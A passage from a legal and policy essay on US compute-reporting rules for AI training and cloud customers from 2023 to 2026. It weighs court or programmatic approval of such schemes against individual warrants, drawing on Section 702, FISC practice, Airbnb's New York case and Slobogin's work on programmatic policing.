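His reasoning about scale is harder to reconcile with *Shultz*. Banks also file reports month after month about customers whom nobody suspects, and the Supreme Court did not require the Treasury to try subpoenas first. The best explanation is probably that the bank rule had a high threshold and the rental law had none. Another judge might still have given the city more credit for writing a precise and neutral rule. Engelmayer's ruling was also preliminary and does not bind courts elsewhere.

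Airbnb also argued that the city's law conflicted with the Stored Communications Act, an argument that could matter more for cloud computing. The Act, part of the same 1986 statute that was an obstacle for the phone-records program, bars companies that provide remote computing services to the public from giving customer records to a government without consent or legal process. Engelmayer found this argument less persuasive and was not ready to accept it, because hosts had to accept terms that allowed disclosure to governments. A state that wanted compute reports would face the same objection from cloud providers, and might have to rely on consent that customers give by clicking through a contract. Congress could avoid the problem by writing an exception into federal law.

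In late 2019, the judge reluctantly gave the parties until December 13 to agree on the facts before a final ruling, according to Justia. They settled in 2020, and the city narrowed the reports that year through Local Law 64. Reports became quarterly, and the duty now mainly covers listings for a whole home or for three or more guests, which are more likely to break the housing law. This brought the law closer to the bank rule, since a host who rents a spare room to a couple no longer appears in the reports.

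### When approval of the whole scheme is a gain

American law doesn't seem to require a judge's advance approval for a standing duty to report, provided that the duty is limited and companies can object before they pay a penalty. Programmatic approval would therefore be an extra safeguard for a scheme that reports only the identity and total usage of very large cloud customers. Congress added a similar safeguard for John Doe tax summonses when it required court approval, which the Supreme Court had not required.

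Requiring a judge to approve the scheme in advance could help considerably, because lawsuits usually come after a rule has started to do damage. Gomez Escobar lost customers within a week. The judge would at least ask why the agency had chosen its threshold. But if the judge heard only from the agency, the review might add little to what public comments would reveal, and it could do harm if later courts used the approval as a reason not to hear companies' objections. A statute could prevent that by preserving companies' right to sue.

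The same approval can reduce protection where the government would otherwise need grounds against each person. Section 702 replaced a judge's finding about each target with one yearly decision about procedures. A compute scheme could make a similar change if it let officials read customers' code or stored files, which would ordinarily require a warrant. Customers would then have less protection than before, even if a judge examined the program with great care.

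A scheme could also move from one situation to the other after a judge approved it. An agency might begin by collecting totals for a few very large users, then lower the threshold or ask what each job was for. If the first approval automatically covered those changes, the agency could use a modest reporting rule to get information it could not have demanded on its own authority. The approval should therefore cover only the threshold and the list of facts that the judge considered.

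## Compute-reporting rules from 2023 to 2026

Since 2023 the US government has ordered, proposed or adopted five measures that make companies report on computing power. In all five, the information goes to the Commerce Department. None requires a court, or any other body outside the executive branch, to approve the scheme or the individual reports in advance.

| Measure | Who reports | About whom | Threshold | How often |
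|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, October 2023 | AI developers and owners of large clusters | themselves | 10²⁶ operations for a training run, 10²⁰ operations a second for a cluster | ongoing |
| Proposed rule, January 2024 | cloud providers | foreign customers | training of certain large AI models (identity checks had no minimum) | within 15 days |
| Proposed rule, September 2024 | AI developers and owners of large clusters | themselves | the same as in the 2023 order | quarterly |
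| Chip-export rule, January 2026 | exporters selling certain chips to China | the buyer's remote users | none | with each license application |
| Remote-access rule, November 2026 | exporters and data centers | customers based in China and certain other countries | computing power equal to about 760 Nvidia H200 chips | when they need a license |

The November rule also requires monthly reports for a separate exemption. Only the two 2026 rules are now in force.

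### Developers reporting on themselves

President Biden's order of October 30, 2023, required two kinds of reports. A company training, or planning to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations had to describe the work, share the results of its safety tests, and report who held the model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and how it protected them. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10²³ operations. Anyone who acquired or owned a large enough computing cluster also had to report its location and total computing power.

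The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the President gather information about industries that matter to national defense. Officials can demand the information by regulation or subpoena, and they need a judge only if a company refuses. The Act requires a "competent authority" to define the scope and purpose of an inquiry first, but that authority can be an official in the executive branch. The Act also restricts the disclosure of companies' confidential information, which protects a developer from leaks to its rivals but doesn't stop an official from looking through its old reports.

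The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, ran a pilot survey of developers in 2024 and proposed a permanent rule that September. The rule would have required companies to report each quarter any training run or cluster above the thresholds, including those planned for the next six months. BIS would then have sent questions, which companies would have had 30 days to answer. BIS estimated that no more than 15 companies were over the thresholds.

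President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, before BIS had finished the rule. The Defense Production Act remained, so a later administration could have started again, but BIS does not appear to have revived the proposal. The program lost its mandate in a day because it depended on a President's instruction, whereas a Section 702 approval can remain in effect after its statute expires. The European Union legislated its own version in the AI Act, which requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing 10²⁵ operations.

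### Cloud providers reporting on foreign customers

The Commerce Department wrote its January 2024 proposed rule to carry out two presidential orders. Trump signed the first on the last full day of his first term to stop foreign hackers from renting American servers anonymously. Biden's 2023 order extended that effort to AI training.

Under the proposal, American cloud providers would have had to identify their foreign customers and verify their identities. They would have collected information including names, addresses, means of payment, contact details and IP addresses. The requirement had no minimum size and covered even free trials. Providers would have kept these records themselves and certified to the department each year that they had a program for checking identities.

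Under the proposal, a provider would have had 15 days to report to the government a transaction in which a foreign customer might train a large AI model that could help with malicious hacking. The proposal left the exact threshold for a later notice, but Biden's order set an interim threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

The public comment period closed in April 2024, and the department had not issued a final rule when Trump revoked Biden's order. The revocation removed the instruction to collect reports on AI training but left Trump's 2021 order in place. The department could therefore still issue a final rule on identity checks, though it does not seem to have done so.

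### January 2026: a list of remote users

The next reporting duty was a condition of exporting certain chips to China or Macau. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set it in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which covers the Nvidia H200 and chips of similar or lower performance. BIS had presumed that it would deny export licenses for these chips, but it now considers each application on its merits if the exporter meets a list of conditions.

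One condition is that the exporter must give BIS a list of the buyer's intended "remote end users," the customers who will rent the chips over the internet. The list covers users in Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela, and users whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in one of those places. The exporter gets the names from the buyer or someone else involved in the sale.

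The rule sets no minimum amount of computing for a user to appear on the list. If a Chinese cloud company buys the chips, most of its customers are presumably in China, so the list could include nearly everyone who uses those machines. New York's first rental law had the same feature, and a judge blocked it partly for that reason. However, the exporter submits the list with a license application, not every month. The list still matters after that, because the exporter must verify that the buyer will not pass model weights trained on the chips to an undisclosed user without BIS's authorization.

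The exporter must also send BIS a description of how the buyer checks its customers' identities to keep out military and intelligence users, weapons programs and blacklisted companies. BIS promises to routinely confirm relevant parts of these certifications, "using any methods it deems appropriate."

The rule requires an outside check only of the hardware. Before each shipment, an American testing laboratory must confirm that the chips perform as described, which it may do by testing a sample. The laboratory must have no financial interest in the sale beyond its fee, but it is not independent of the government, because BIS can revoke its qualification at any time and for any reason. No comparable outside party reviews the list of remote users or what officials do with it.

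### November 2026: what counts as "significant"

Chinese companies could also rent American chips in other countries. BIS had held since 2009 that providing computing power over a network was outside the export rules, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The November rule narrows that view by regulating the chips in the data center.

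The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a license to send advanced chips to any data center in the world that will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to companies based in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China. A company counts as based there if its ultimate parent is. The exporter needs the license only if it has "knowledge" of this use. In export law, knowledge includes being aware that the use is highly probable, so an exporter can't protect itself by deliberately not asking.

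"Significant" means more than 12 million units of aggregate total processing performance (TPP), according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is roughly 15,800, and the threshold equals about 760 H200s.

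The November threshold of 12 million units of TPP equals 7.5 × 10¹⁷ 16-bit operations a second, less than a hundredth of the 10²⁰ that triggered a cluster report under Biden's order. At that rate, a customer would need more than four years to perform 10²⁶ operations, even with the chips always running at full speed. The threshold will cover much computing that has nothing to do with training the largest models.

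It is also better designed. Many chips can perform twice as many operations a second if each operation uses half as many bits. TPP adjusts for the number of bits, whereas Biden's order did not. TPP also measures available capacity, so a provider only has to know how many chips it has set aside for a customer and does not have to estimate how efficiently the customer's software used them.

The threshold applies to a single data center or to several "linked" ones that share work and data as a unified whole. If a Chinese company rents 500 H200s in Malaysia and 500 in Japan, each site is under the threshold but the two together are over it, so whether the threshold applies to the combined total depends on how the operator has connected them. Morrison Foerster describes the limit as applying to computing for "companies" from the listed countries, while Wiley's alert refers to "an entity." If operators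 have to add up all such customers, ten firms with 100 chips each would exceed the threshold.

The rule places these duties on companies:

- **Customer checks.** Data centers, foreign chip factories and exporters must perform "robust due diligence" on their customers. This includes looking for direct or indirect ownership or control by anyone in Macau or an embargoed country. In Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, the law firm describes similar BIS guidance under which exporters must find out where a customer and its ultimate parent have their headquarters.
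- **Licenses.** The exporter must apply before shipping the chips. If a data center starts serving such customers later, its owner or operator, or whoever makes the transfer, must apply, even if they had no part in the original sale. Data centers that already served them above the threshold have 90 days to get a license.
- **Records.** The export rules have a general five-year retention period. An operator would also have to track how much capacity it gives these customers to know when it needs a license.
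- **Reports.** Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will divert them. There is an exemption for chips going to companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent, on condition that someone reports to BIS.

Accounts differ on who must report. Morrison Foerster names the exporter or whoever later re-exports or transfers the chips. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, describes monthly reports by the American companies that benefit from the exemption. The law firm's account is more detailed and probably more reliable. A company that ships chips to its own foreign data center would fit both descriptions.

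The November rule is therefore mostly a licensing scheme. It does not create a general duty for cloud providers to tell the government about their large customers. A license, like a warrant, is an individual decision about known facts, but the company has to ask the government for permission, and the agency that wants the restriction decides whether to grant it. The location of the customer's headquarters triggers the requirement, whether or not anyone suspects the customer of wrongdoing.

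### Four kinds of compute data

The five measures ask for information of very different sensitivity, even when they use similar thresholds.

A developer's report about itself is the least troubling for privacy, because the developer knows what it has sent and can object. Such a report can still contain valuable secrets. The 2023 order covered planned training runs, security measures and test results, which a rival would probably want more than the number of operations.

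Under both the January 2024 proposal and the January 2026 rule, providers report on their customers, so the people with the most to lose may not know about the report. The 2026 rule adds an intermediary, since a Chinese buyer gives its customers' names to an American exporter, which passes them to BIS. A customer with a good objection would have to persuade one of these two companies, both of which want the sale to go through.

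Continuous usage records reveal more than either. An hourly log of a customer's chips could show when a training run started, failed and restarted, and how quickly the company was expanding. None of the five measures requires providers to send the government such a log. But the November rule gives data centers a reason to keep a simpler one, because a customer who adds a few chips at a time can cross the threshold on any day. The government can ask for these records once they exist.

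None of the measures expressly orders anyone to inspect a workload, which could mean looking at a customer's code or data, but some of their terms are hard to apply without doing so. The November rule exempts "commercial recommender systems." A Chinese retailer could rent 2,000 H200s to recommend products to shoppers without triggering the license requirement, but the data center would need a license if the retailer used the same chips to train a language model. The operator can ask what the chips are for and perhaps compare the answer with the customer's line of business, which Avellar and Grunewald consider a weak check. If BIS wanted better proof, the operator might have to inspect the workload itself.

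The January 2024 proposal had a similar difficulty, since a provider had to recognize that a customer was training an AI model. Exemptions and narrow definitions, though usually concessions to companies, can make compute reporting more intrusive because somebody has to establish who qualifies. A plain capacity threshold covers more customers but requires the provider to know less about each one.

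### What rulemaking offers instead of a judge

American agencies have a way to examine a whole program before it starts. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, an agency normally publishes a proposed rule with its reasons and invites comments from anyone. It must respond to important objections and usually has to publish the final rule at least 30 days before it takes effect. People harmed by the rule can then sue, and a court can strike it down if the agency exceeded its powers, skipped a required step or ignored a serious problem.

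This is review of a program because the comments and the lawsuit concern the threshold, the facts companies must report and the cost. Nobody decides whether a particular customer belongs in the database. Unlike the FISA court's yearly review, the process is public and lets companies supply their own figures. In 2024, for example, cloud providers could have told the Commerce Department how many free-trial accounts they had and what it would cost to verify each one.

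The process also has weaknesses. The agency judges its own proposal, and a court gets involved only if somebody sues, often after companies have begun to comply. The review isn't repeated every year. Most of the faults the FISA court found were in how agencies ran the program, and comments on a proposed rule come too early to reveal faults of that kind.

The Paperwork Reduction Act, a less familiar statute, comes closer to programmatic approval. An agency that wants to collect the same information from ten or more people generally needs approval from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). OMB considers whether the agency needs the information and how much work responding will take. Its approval lasts up to three years, and no one can be penalized for ignoring a demand that lacks a valid approval number. So the executive branch already approves reporting schemes as a whole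 and has to renew its approval, but OMB answers to the same President as the agency.

Approval can involve little new review, as the January 2026 rule shows. The Bureau of Industry and Security treated the list of remote users as part of collections that OMB had already approved, chiefly its general license application form, rather than as a new collection needing its own approval. It expected 100 more applications a year and 28.3 more hours of work in total, or about 17 minutes per application. But the same document also gives a figure of 29.7 minutes per application, which would make the total 49.5 hours.

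Both figures look far too low. An exporter has to obtain the names of the buyer's remote users, describe the buyer's identity checks and security, and gather evidence about chip supplies in the United States. Companies would very likely have pointed this out if BIS had asked for comments.

### How the export rules skipped those steps

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts export rules from the usual requirements for notice, public comment and a delay before they take effect. BIS used the full exemption for the January rule, which became final and took effect the day it was published. BIS also did not prepare the analysis of effects on small businesses that normally accompanies a proposed rule.

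The November rule was an "interim final rule," which takes effect while the agency is still collecting comments. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, notes that agencies often reserve this form for emergencies. BIS put the text on public display on November 16, and the rule took effect three days later. Comments are due by January 19, 2027. The 90-day period for existing data centers ends on February 17, so operators may have to apply for licenses before BIS has answered any objection to the threshold. Morrison Foerster advises companies to consider commenting on the threshold and on how the rule adds up linked data centers.

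In its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the bureau said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council (NSC), the President's security staff, wrote and directed the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan that they had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written. Neither the Treasury nor the NSC is independent of the President, so their involvement does little to replace outside review.

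A later lawsuit would also be difficult. The 2018 Act exempts BIS's decisions from the provisions normally used to challenge federal rules in court. A company could still argue that a rule was unconstitutional or clearly beyond the bureau's powers. But it would struggle to bring a claim that officials ignored the cost of compliance, an argument that helped the San Diego money-services shop keep the border order blocked.

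There is a reasonable argument for issuing export controls quickly. If BIS had proposed the November rule and waited several months, Chinese companies could have rushed to sign contracts and exporters could have shipped more chips. The argument is weaker for data centers already serving these customers, since BIS gave them three months anyway. It is weaker still for a reporting duty, because a company gains little from advance warning if its use will appear in the first report.

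Both 2024 proposals were opened for public comment before they could take effect, and neither appears to have become law. The two 2026 rules took effect without public comment. A domestic compute-reporting scheme would not automatically qualify for the export exemption, but officials could be tempted to create such a scheme through export licenses and conditions on chip sales, where they can act within days and courts are unlikely to review their reasons.

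## Applying both models to a compute-reporting scheme

The main kinds of approval compare as follows on the five questions. The table includes bank reports, which have no approver, for contrast.

| | What the government shows | Test | Who picks the people affected | Who approves later searches | Approver's power when officials break the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional FISA order | sworn facts about one target and each facility | probable cause | the agency proposes, the judge decides | the agency | limit or end the surveillance |
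| Section 702 | certifications, procedures, compliance reports | a checklist, plus the reasonableness of the procedures | NSA and FBI staff | the agency | order a correction, limit or end the program |
| British bulk interception warrant | the minister's decision and reasons | necessity and proportionality, with some deference | GCHQ staff, after collection | a minister and a judge for messages of people in Britain, otherwise the agency | refuse renewal |
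| Phone-records orders, 2006–2015 | NSA's account of the program | relevance to an investigation | nobody (nearly every customer) | NSA, later the FISC | restrict searches, as in 2009 |
| Inspection warrant | a selection plan and the site's place in it | neutral and reasonable standards | the agency's plan | not at issue | refuse the next warrant |
| John Doe tax summons | evidence about a class of taxpayers | reasonable basis to suspect the class | the IRS's definition of the class | the IRS | narrow the demand if the company resists |
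| Bank cash reports | nothing | none in advance | a dollar threshold | the Treasury | no approver, though courts can act if someone sues |

Under Section 702, an NSA analyst still chooses each target after the court's approval. Once a judge or other independent official approves a compute threshold, however, the reporting scheme covers every customer above it, so setting the threshold determines who is targeted.

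If an agency sets the reporting threshold ten times too low, it wrongly requires reports on every customer between that threshold and the correct one. A cloud provider that reported every customer above the agency's threshold would still score 100% on compliance.

### How a lower threshold changes who is covered

Some arithmetic shows how much depends on the number. Assume, as in the earlier rental example, that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. Assume also that a chip rents for $3 an hour and never sits idle. Each chip then performs about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations a day, so a job of 10²⁶ operations takes about 2.9 million chip-days and a job of 10²³ takes about 2,900.

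| Threshold (operations) | Chip-days | Chips needed to reach it in 90 days | Rental cost | Known models above it, spring 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 2.9 million | 32,000 | $208 million | 2 |
| 10²⁵ | 290,000 | 3,200 | $21 million | about 30 |
| 10²³ | 2,900 | 32 | $210,000 | at least 324 |

The first two model counts come from Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), and the third from Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). The cost in the bottom row is consistent with Our World in Data's *Number of large-scale AI systems released per year* (2026), which puts training at that scale at hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. Faster chips would reduce all the chip-day figures.

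With a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, the scheme covers companies that can spend a couple of hundred million dollars on one job. At 10²³, it can also cover an ordinary customer who trains nothing notable. A single server with eight chips running all year uses 2,920 chip-days, just over the lower threshold. A hospital research group or a newspaper that runs its own translation software might rent such a server.

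That example adds up a whole year's use. The same server would be far below 10²³ operations in any one quarter. If the rule set no time limit, almost every long-term customer would eventually cross the threshold, so a reviewer needs to know the counting period as well as the threshold. The rule must also specify whether it counts only training. Kumar and Manning assumed that 60% of AI computing in 2025 and 2026 would go to things other than training released models, such as experiments and answering users' requests. A rule that counted these uses too would cover customers who don't appear in any list of models.

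The counts also go out of date quickly. Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ operations by the start of 2027, with 10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one. Kumar and Manning expect between 45 and 148 by the end of 2028. These projections count models, and one company can train several. Epoch AI separately lists 33 models above 10²⁵ operations from only 12 developers, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic trained 19 of them. At the same ratio, 30 models would mean about 11 developers.

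The 606 people and groups targeted under individual FISA orders in 2025 are a rough guide to how many cases individualized review can handle. The figure isn't a ceiling, since ODNI counted 759 in 2023 and Congress could fund more judges. A reviewer could easily consider 11 developers individually. But at a threshold of 10²³ operations, covering just two customers for each of the 324 models counted in 2025 would produce 648 cases. The actual number could be much higher, and nobody seems to have published an estimate.

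Tying the threshold to the largest training run so far could stop the group from growing. Kumar and Manning forecast that 14 to 16 models a year would fall within a factor of ten of the largest, with little change through 2028. A reviewer could approve that formula and know roughly how many users it would cover. But the size of the largest run may be a trade secret, and publishing the threshold would reveal it. There's also a safety problem, because each new largest run would raise the threshold, which could then exclude models that were worrying last year and still are.

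### What the reviewer of a whole program would need to see

Suppose a law requires cloud providers to report every customer that has used more than 10²⁶ operations in the past year, and an agency asks a reviewer to approve the program for another year. The application could contain either evidence on each point or responsible-sounding language that commits the agency to very little. All the details in this table are invented.

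| Subject | An application with evidence | An application with only the right wording |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | why 10²⁶ and not 10²⁵, with the useful reports expected at each | "The threshold identifies significant users." |
| Number covered | about 11 customers; the agency must return if the total passes 20 | "The rule applies to covered users." |
| Facts reported | identity, chip-days, dates and location, with a reason for each | "Providers report relevant information." |
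| Retention | deletion after two years, with proof that last year's deletions happened | "Reports are kept no longer than necessary." |
| Sharing | a list of offices, their permitted uses and past disclosures | "Sharing is consistent with law." |
| Searches | an automatic log that the reviewer can open at any time | "Staff follow approved procedures." |
| Last year's results | how many reports led to an inquiry, and how many were wrong | "The program remains vital." |

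If the reviewer only checks that the application covers every subject, both versions pass. The agency could also lower the threshold tenfold without making the second version harder to approve, because only one digit would change.

A reviewer needs the previous period's results to judge the threshold properly. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 30 customers were above the threshold last year and six of the reports told officials something useful that they didn't already know. The agency now wants to lower the threshold to 10²⁵ and expects 150 reports, eight of them useful. The change would add 120 reports but only two useful ones, or one in 60, compared with one in five last year. A reviewer who saw only the overall average, one in 19, would miss this difference. With last year's results, a reviewer might still approve the lower threshold, since one hidden training run could matter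 a great deal, but would know how few useful reports it was expected to add.

Most of the subjects in the table appear in principles that the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and professors, adopted in 2022 for policing without individual suspicion. *Administrative Regulation of Programmatic Policing* (Slobogin, 2023) explains the two relevant chapters, for which Slobogin was principally responsible. Under the principles, officials should start a program of this kind only if they have "a sound basis" for believing that it will achieve an important aim, and if that aim outweighs the intrusion. For databases, the principles call for deletion after a fixed period wherever feasible, accuracy checks, a way for people to correct errors, and an unalterable record of every use. They also call for public statistics, including how many people are in each database and how often officials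 broke the access rules.

Slobogin concedes that "sound basis" is vague. This vagueness matters more for compute reporting than for a police checkpoint, because compute reporting does not have years of results to draw on. The first approval could therefore be short, perhaps six months, and require the agency to return with figures. An approval should also end when the law behind it expires. The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Bad Few Weeks for Mass Surveillance* (2026) reports that the Section 702 approval continued after the law expired, although the House had rejected a short extension of the law by 198 votes to 218 the day before.

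The reviewer would need a source of facts other than the agency. Cloud providers know how many customers fall between two possible thresholds, and they could give the reviewer that number without naming anyone. Facts like these led the IRS to narrow its Coinbase summons.

### Where individual warrants fail and where they work

*Fourth Amendment Hydraulics and Programmatic Surveillance*, a law review article, describes programmatic surveillance as "suspicionless and prospective," so an agency looking for unknown users has nobody to name in a warrant application.

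Public evidence might supply the names. Epoch AI's list is a good test of this because its researchers used only outside information, such as developers' announcements, hardware and scores on standard tests, to look for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. They found 33, along with another 22 that they thought were below the threshold but could not confidently rule out. They had to estimate some models' training compute from test scores, and this method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when they tried it on models whose compute was known.

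That accuracy would sometimes be enough for a judge. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 4.6 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok-3, so even with an error of that size, the true figure would be far above 10²⁵. But the method starts from models that somebody has disclosed, so it would miss a customer that trains a model in secret.

A warrant works much better once officials have a named company and a specific concern. Suppose a provider reports that a little-known company used 3.5 million chip-days. The company tells the agency that it was running a shopping service, but a former employee swears that it was training a large model and hiding this from regulators. The agency could ask a judge for permission to inspect the company's jobs on certain machines over certain dates. The judge could then evaluate specific evidence and limit the scope of the search.

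Even here there are complications:

- **The suspected offense.** Unless the law creates a duty that the customer may have broken, such as a duty to disclose a large training run, there is nothing for probable cause to be about.
- **What the provider can see.** *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) notes that some providers sell "confidential" computing, which makes it technically impossible for them to look at the customer's data. The judge would then have to direct the order at the customer, who would learn of the investigation.
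- **Other people's data.** The machines of a company that runs a chatbot may hold its users' conversations. An order against one target can reach many people. ODNI counted 268,369 unique identifiers in the information collected under FISA's business-records orders in 2025, up from 63,260 the year before. A judge would need to exclude users' data or require somebody to filter it out.

The warrant could still be useful, but Congress would have to enact the duty to disclose before judges could enforce it, and an agency might learn more from questioning the customer than from searching the provider's machines.

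### The argument for judging programs as programs

Slobogin argues against individual warrants using a dispute over surveillance planes. In May 2020, Baltimore began a six-month trial in which planes photographed about 32 square miles of the city every second during the day. People appeared as blurry dots. The program kept the images for 45 days, and analysts consulted them after a murder, shooting, armed robbery or carjacking to trace who had been nearby. In 2021, a federal appeals court ruled eight to seven that the police needed a warrant to use the images.

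Slobogin agrees that the planes conducted a search but thinks the court chose the wrong remedy. No judge can issue a warrant to photograph a whole city before a crime has happened, so the ruling in effect banned the program, however useful it might have been. He argues that the program's real fault was that the city council never authorized it and the public never got to comment on formal rules for it.

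In their place, he proposes four requirements from administrative law, which should apply whenever officials intentionally collect information about large numbers of innocent people:

1. The legislature authorizes the program and sets limits.
2. The agency publishes its rules and takes comments.
3. A court can make the agency justify those rules with evidence, a process lawyers call hard-look review.
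4. Officials apply the rules evenly.

The Supreme Court has accepted something like this for business inspections. In *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), it upheld warrantless mine inspections because the law required inspectors to visit every mine, set how often they came and specified the standards mines had to meet. Slobogin reads such cases as a sign that detailed rules can provide some of the protection the Constitution requires.

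A compute threshold fits Slobogin's fourth requirement well because it treats every customer above it alike. He adds that a rule applied to everyone is likely to affect people with political power, who will resist if it goes too far. I expect that protection to weaken as the threshold falls, because the largest developers would already be filing reports and would have little reason to object when smaller customers had to do the same.

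The proposal also depends on steps an agency can sometimes skip. For example, a scheme built on the export-control law could avoid advance comment and most court review, which would leave only the first and last of Slobogin's requirements in place.

In *The FISC's Stealth Administrative Law*, Renan (2016) welcomes the surveillance court's use of written rules to decide what is reasonable, because this lets judges oversee a whole system as it changes. But she calls the resulting body of law "anemic at best." In her view, intelligence agencies make their rules without the safeguards that keep other agencies within the law and responsive to the public.

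Slobogin and Renan make two of the leading arguments for judging programs as programs, but neither argument supports copying Section 702. Slobogin wants public rules that a court can examine, and Renan thinks the secret version lacks what makes rulemaking legitimate. Compute reporting could meet both demands more easily than foreign surveillance can, because publishing a reporting threshold doesn't alert spies that they are being watched.

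### Does approval protect anyone in particular?

Critics object that approving a program can make it look lawful without protecting any particular person. Berman (2016), in *Quasi-Constitutional Protections and Government Surveillance*, describes widespread criticism of the FISC as a rubber stamp that accepted implausible readings of the law. Margulies, in *Searching for Federal Judicial Power*, points to the absence of an opposing party, whose presence the Supreme Court has linked to sound judging. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) complains that under the FISC's program-wide test, later searches for Americans are made without a warrant.

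The last complaint also applies to compute. If a reviewer approves a database of large users, and an official then looks up one company because its chief executive has criticized the government, the approval doesn't protect the company because it covered the database as a whole. The approval might even make things worse if a court later excused the official for relying on it, as happened with the evidence against Hasbajrami.

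Croner (2021) replies in *To Oversee or to Overrule* that the FISC is not failing at Section 702, given its intended role. That is a fair defense of the judges, but it does not settle whether Congress gave them the right role.

The critics' case seems stronger for searches than for collection. When every large customer has to report the same few billing facts, a judge has no individual decision to check, and the useful protection is a limit on how many customers and facts the scheme covers. Once an official singles out one company, yearly approval is a poor substitute for a judge's review of that decision.

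### What writers on compute governance propose

Few writers on compute governance address this choice. The main proposals in the field cover what providers should report and how to check it. None appears to include a detailed plan for court approval of a reporting scheme, or an extended argument against such approval.

The 2023 know-your-customer proposal nearly addresses the issue when it separates basic reports from access to customers' code and data. It also warns that rules that seriously affect privacy would provoke and weaken the industry. *Governing Through the Cloud* recommends spot checks and occasional investigations of providers, along with rules to keep them sufficiently independent of their customers. It also warns that close partnerships could lead to collusion, which is a concern when a provider has invested in the developer it is supposed to report on.

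*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* notes that cloud customers also want protection from their provider, which might steal their intellectual property. Requiring the provider to investigate what customers are doing would give it a reason to look at their work. These papers identify the interests an approver would have to weigh but leave open who should weigh them.

### Combining the two models

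An obvious compromise is to approve the basic reports as a program and require an individual order for anything deeper. Britain similarly requires a second warrant to read the messages of people in the country. Slobogin's argument also supports this approach, since he accepts that police might need a warrant or other court order to look at recordings related to a particular crime, even if they needed none to make the recordings.

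For compute, it could work in four steps:

1. Providers report identity, chip-days, dates and location for every customer above the approved threshold. Officials may read each report when it arrives.
2. If a report raises a question, the agency asks the customer, who can object in court before facing a penalty.
3. To search a company's older reports or trace its business partners, officials must show a reviewer specific facts that justify it.
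4. To inspect code, data or running jobs, they need a warrant based on probable cause.

The number of orders should be manageable at a high threshold. If the scheme covered 30 customers and officials sought deeper access to one in ten each year, reviewers would decide three requests a year. With 1,000 customers, the same rate would mean 100 requests, still well below the number of applications that the FISC handled in 2025. The one-in-ten rate is only a guess, and a cautious agency might ask far more often.

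The design is slower, and a training run could finish while lawyers prepare an application. An emergency exception would help if officials had to justify each use within a few days. Officials might also lack probable cause for a warrant even after a report shows that an unknown firm has used an enormous amount of computing and the firm gives a vague answer. Lowering the standard for inspections would solve that problem but remove much of the protection.

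The hardest part would be defining deeper access. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* describes automated monitoring that would keep and inspect a customer's logs only when a precise filter detected signs of misuse. An agency could argue that the filter should be treated like the basic reports because no official sees anything until it finds a match. A customer could answer that software is examining all its work without grounds for suspicion. The FBI's unlogged filter raised a similar question. The law should settle this in advance, and it is probably safer to treat any examination of a customer's work, by a person or a program, as deeper access.

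Someone also has to check that the basic reports are complete. An inspection plan like the one in *Barlow's* would be more useful for this than inspections based on suspicion. The agency could choose a few providers at random each year and compare their reports with their billing records. A provider would have no reason to take an inspection as an accusation, and a provider protecting a business partner could not be sure of avoiding one.

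### The reply that companies have weaker privacy claims

A skeptic could say that all this is excessive, because most covered users would be companies, which have no private lives, and the government already requires businesses to report taxes, injuries and pollution. This objection is strong at 10²⁶ operations, where a handful of very rich developers would report a few figures about their use of rented machines. They could also afford excellent lawyers if the agency misbehaved.

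But the law does recognize that companies have a claim. Barlow's and Airbnb were both businesses, and both won. A company's interest also differs from a person's in kind, not only in size. The reports could expose trade secrets, and an official could use them to pressure a firm that had refused a government contract. Rules on sharing and searches would do more to prevent these harms than rules on collection.

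The reply also gets weaker as the threshold falls. The customer with one eight-chip server might be a university lab, a small newspaper or a person working alone, and the date and size of a job could reveal something about an unpublished investigation or a research idea. A scheme that starts with a few large companies can therefore justify a lighter test than a wiretap needs, but the agency should have to make its case again before extending the scheme to such small customers.
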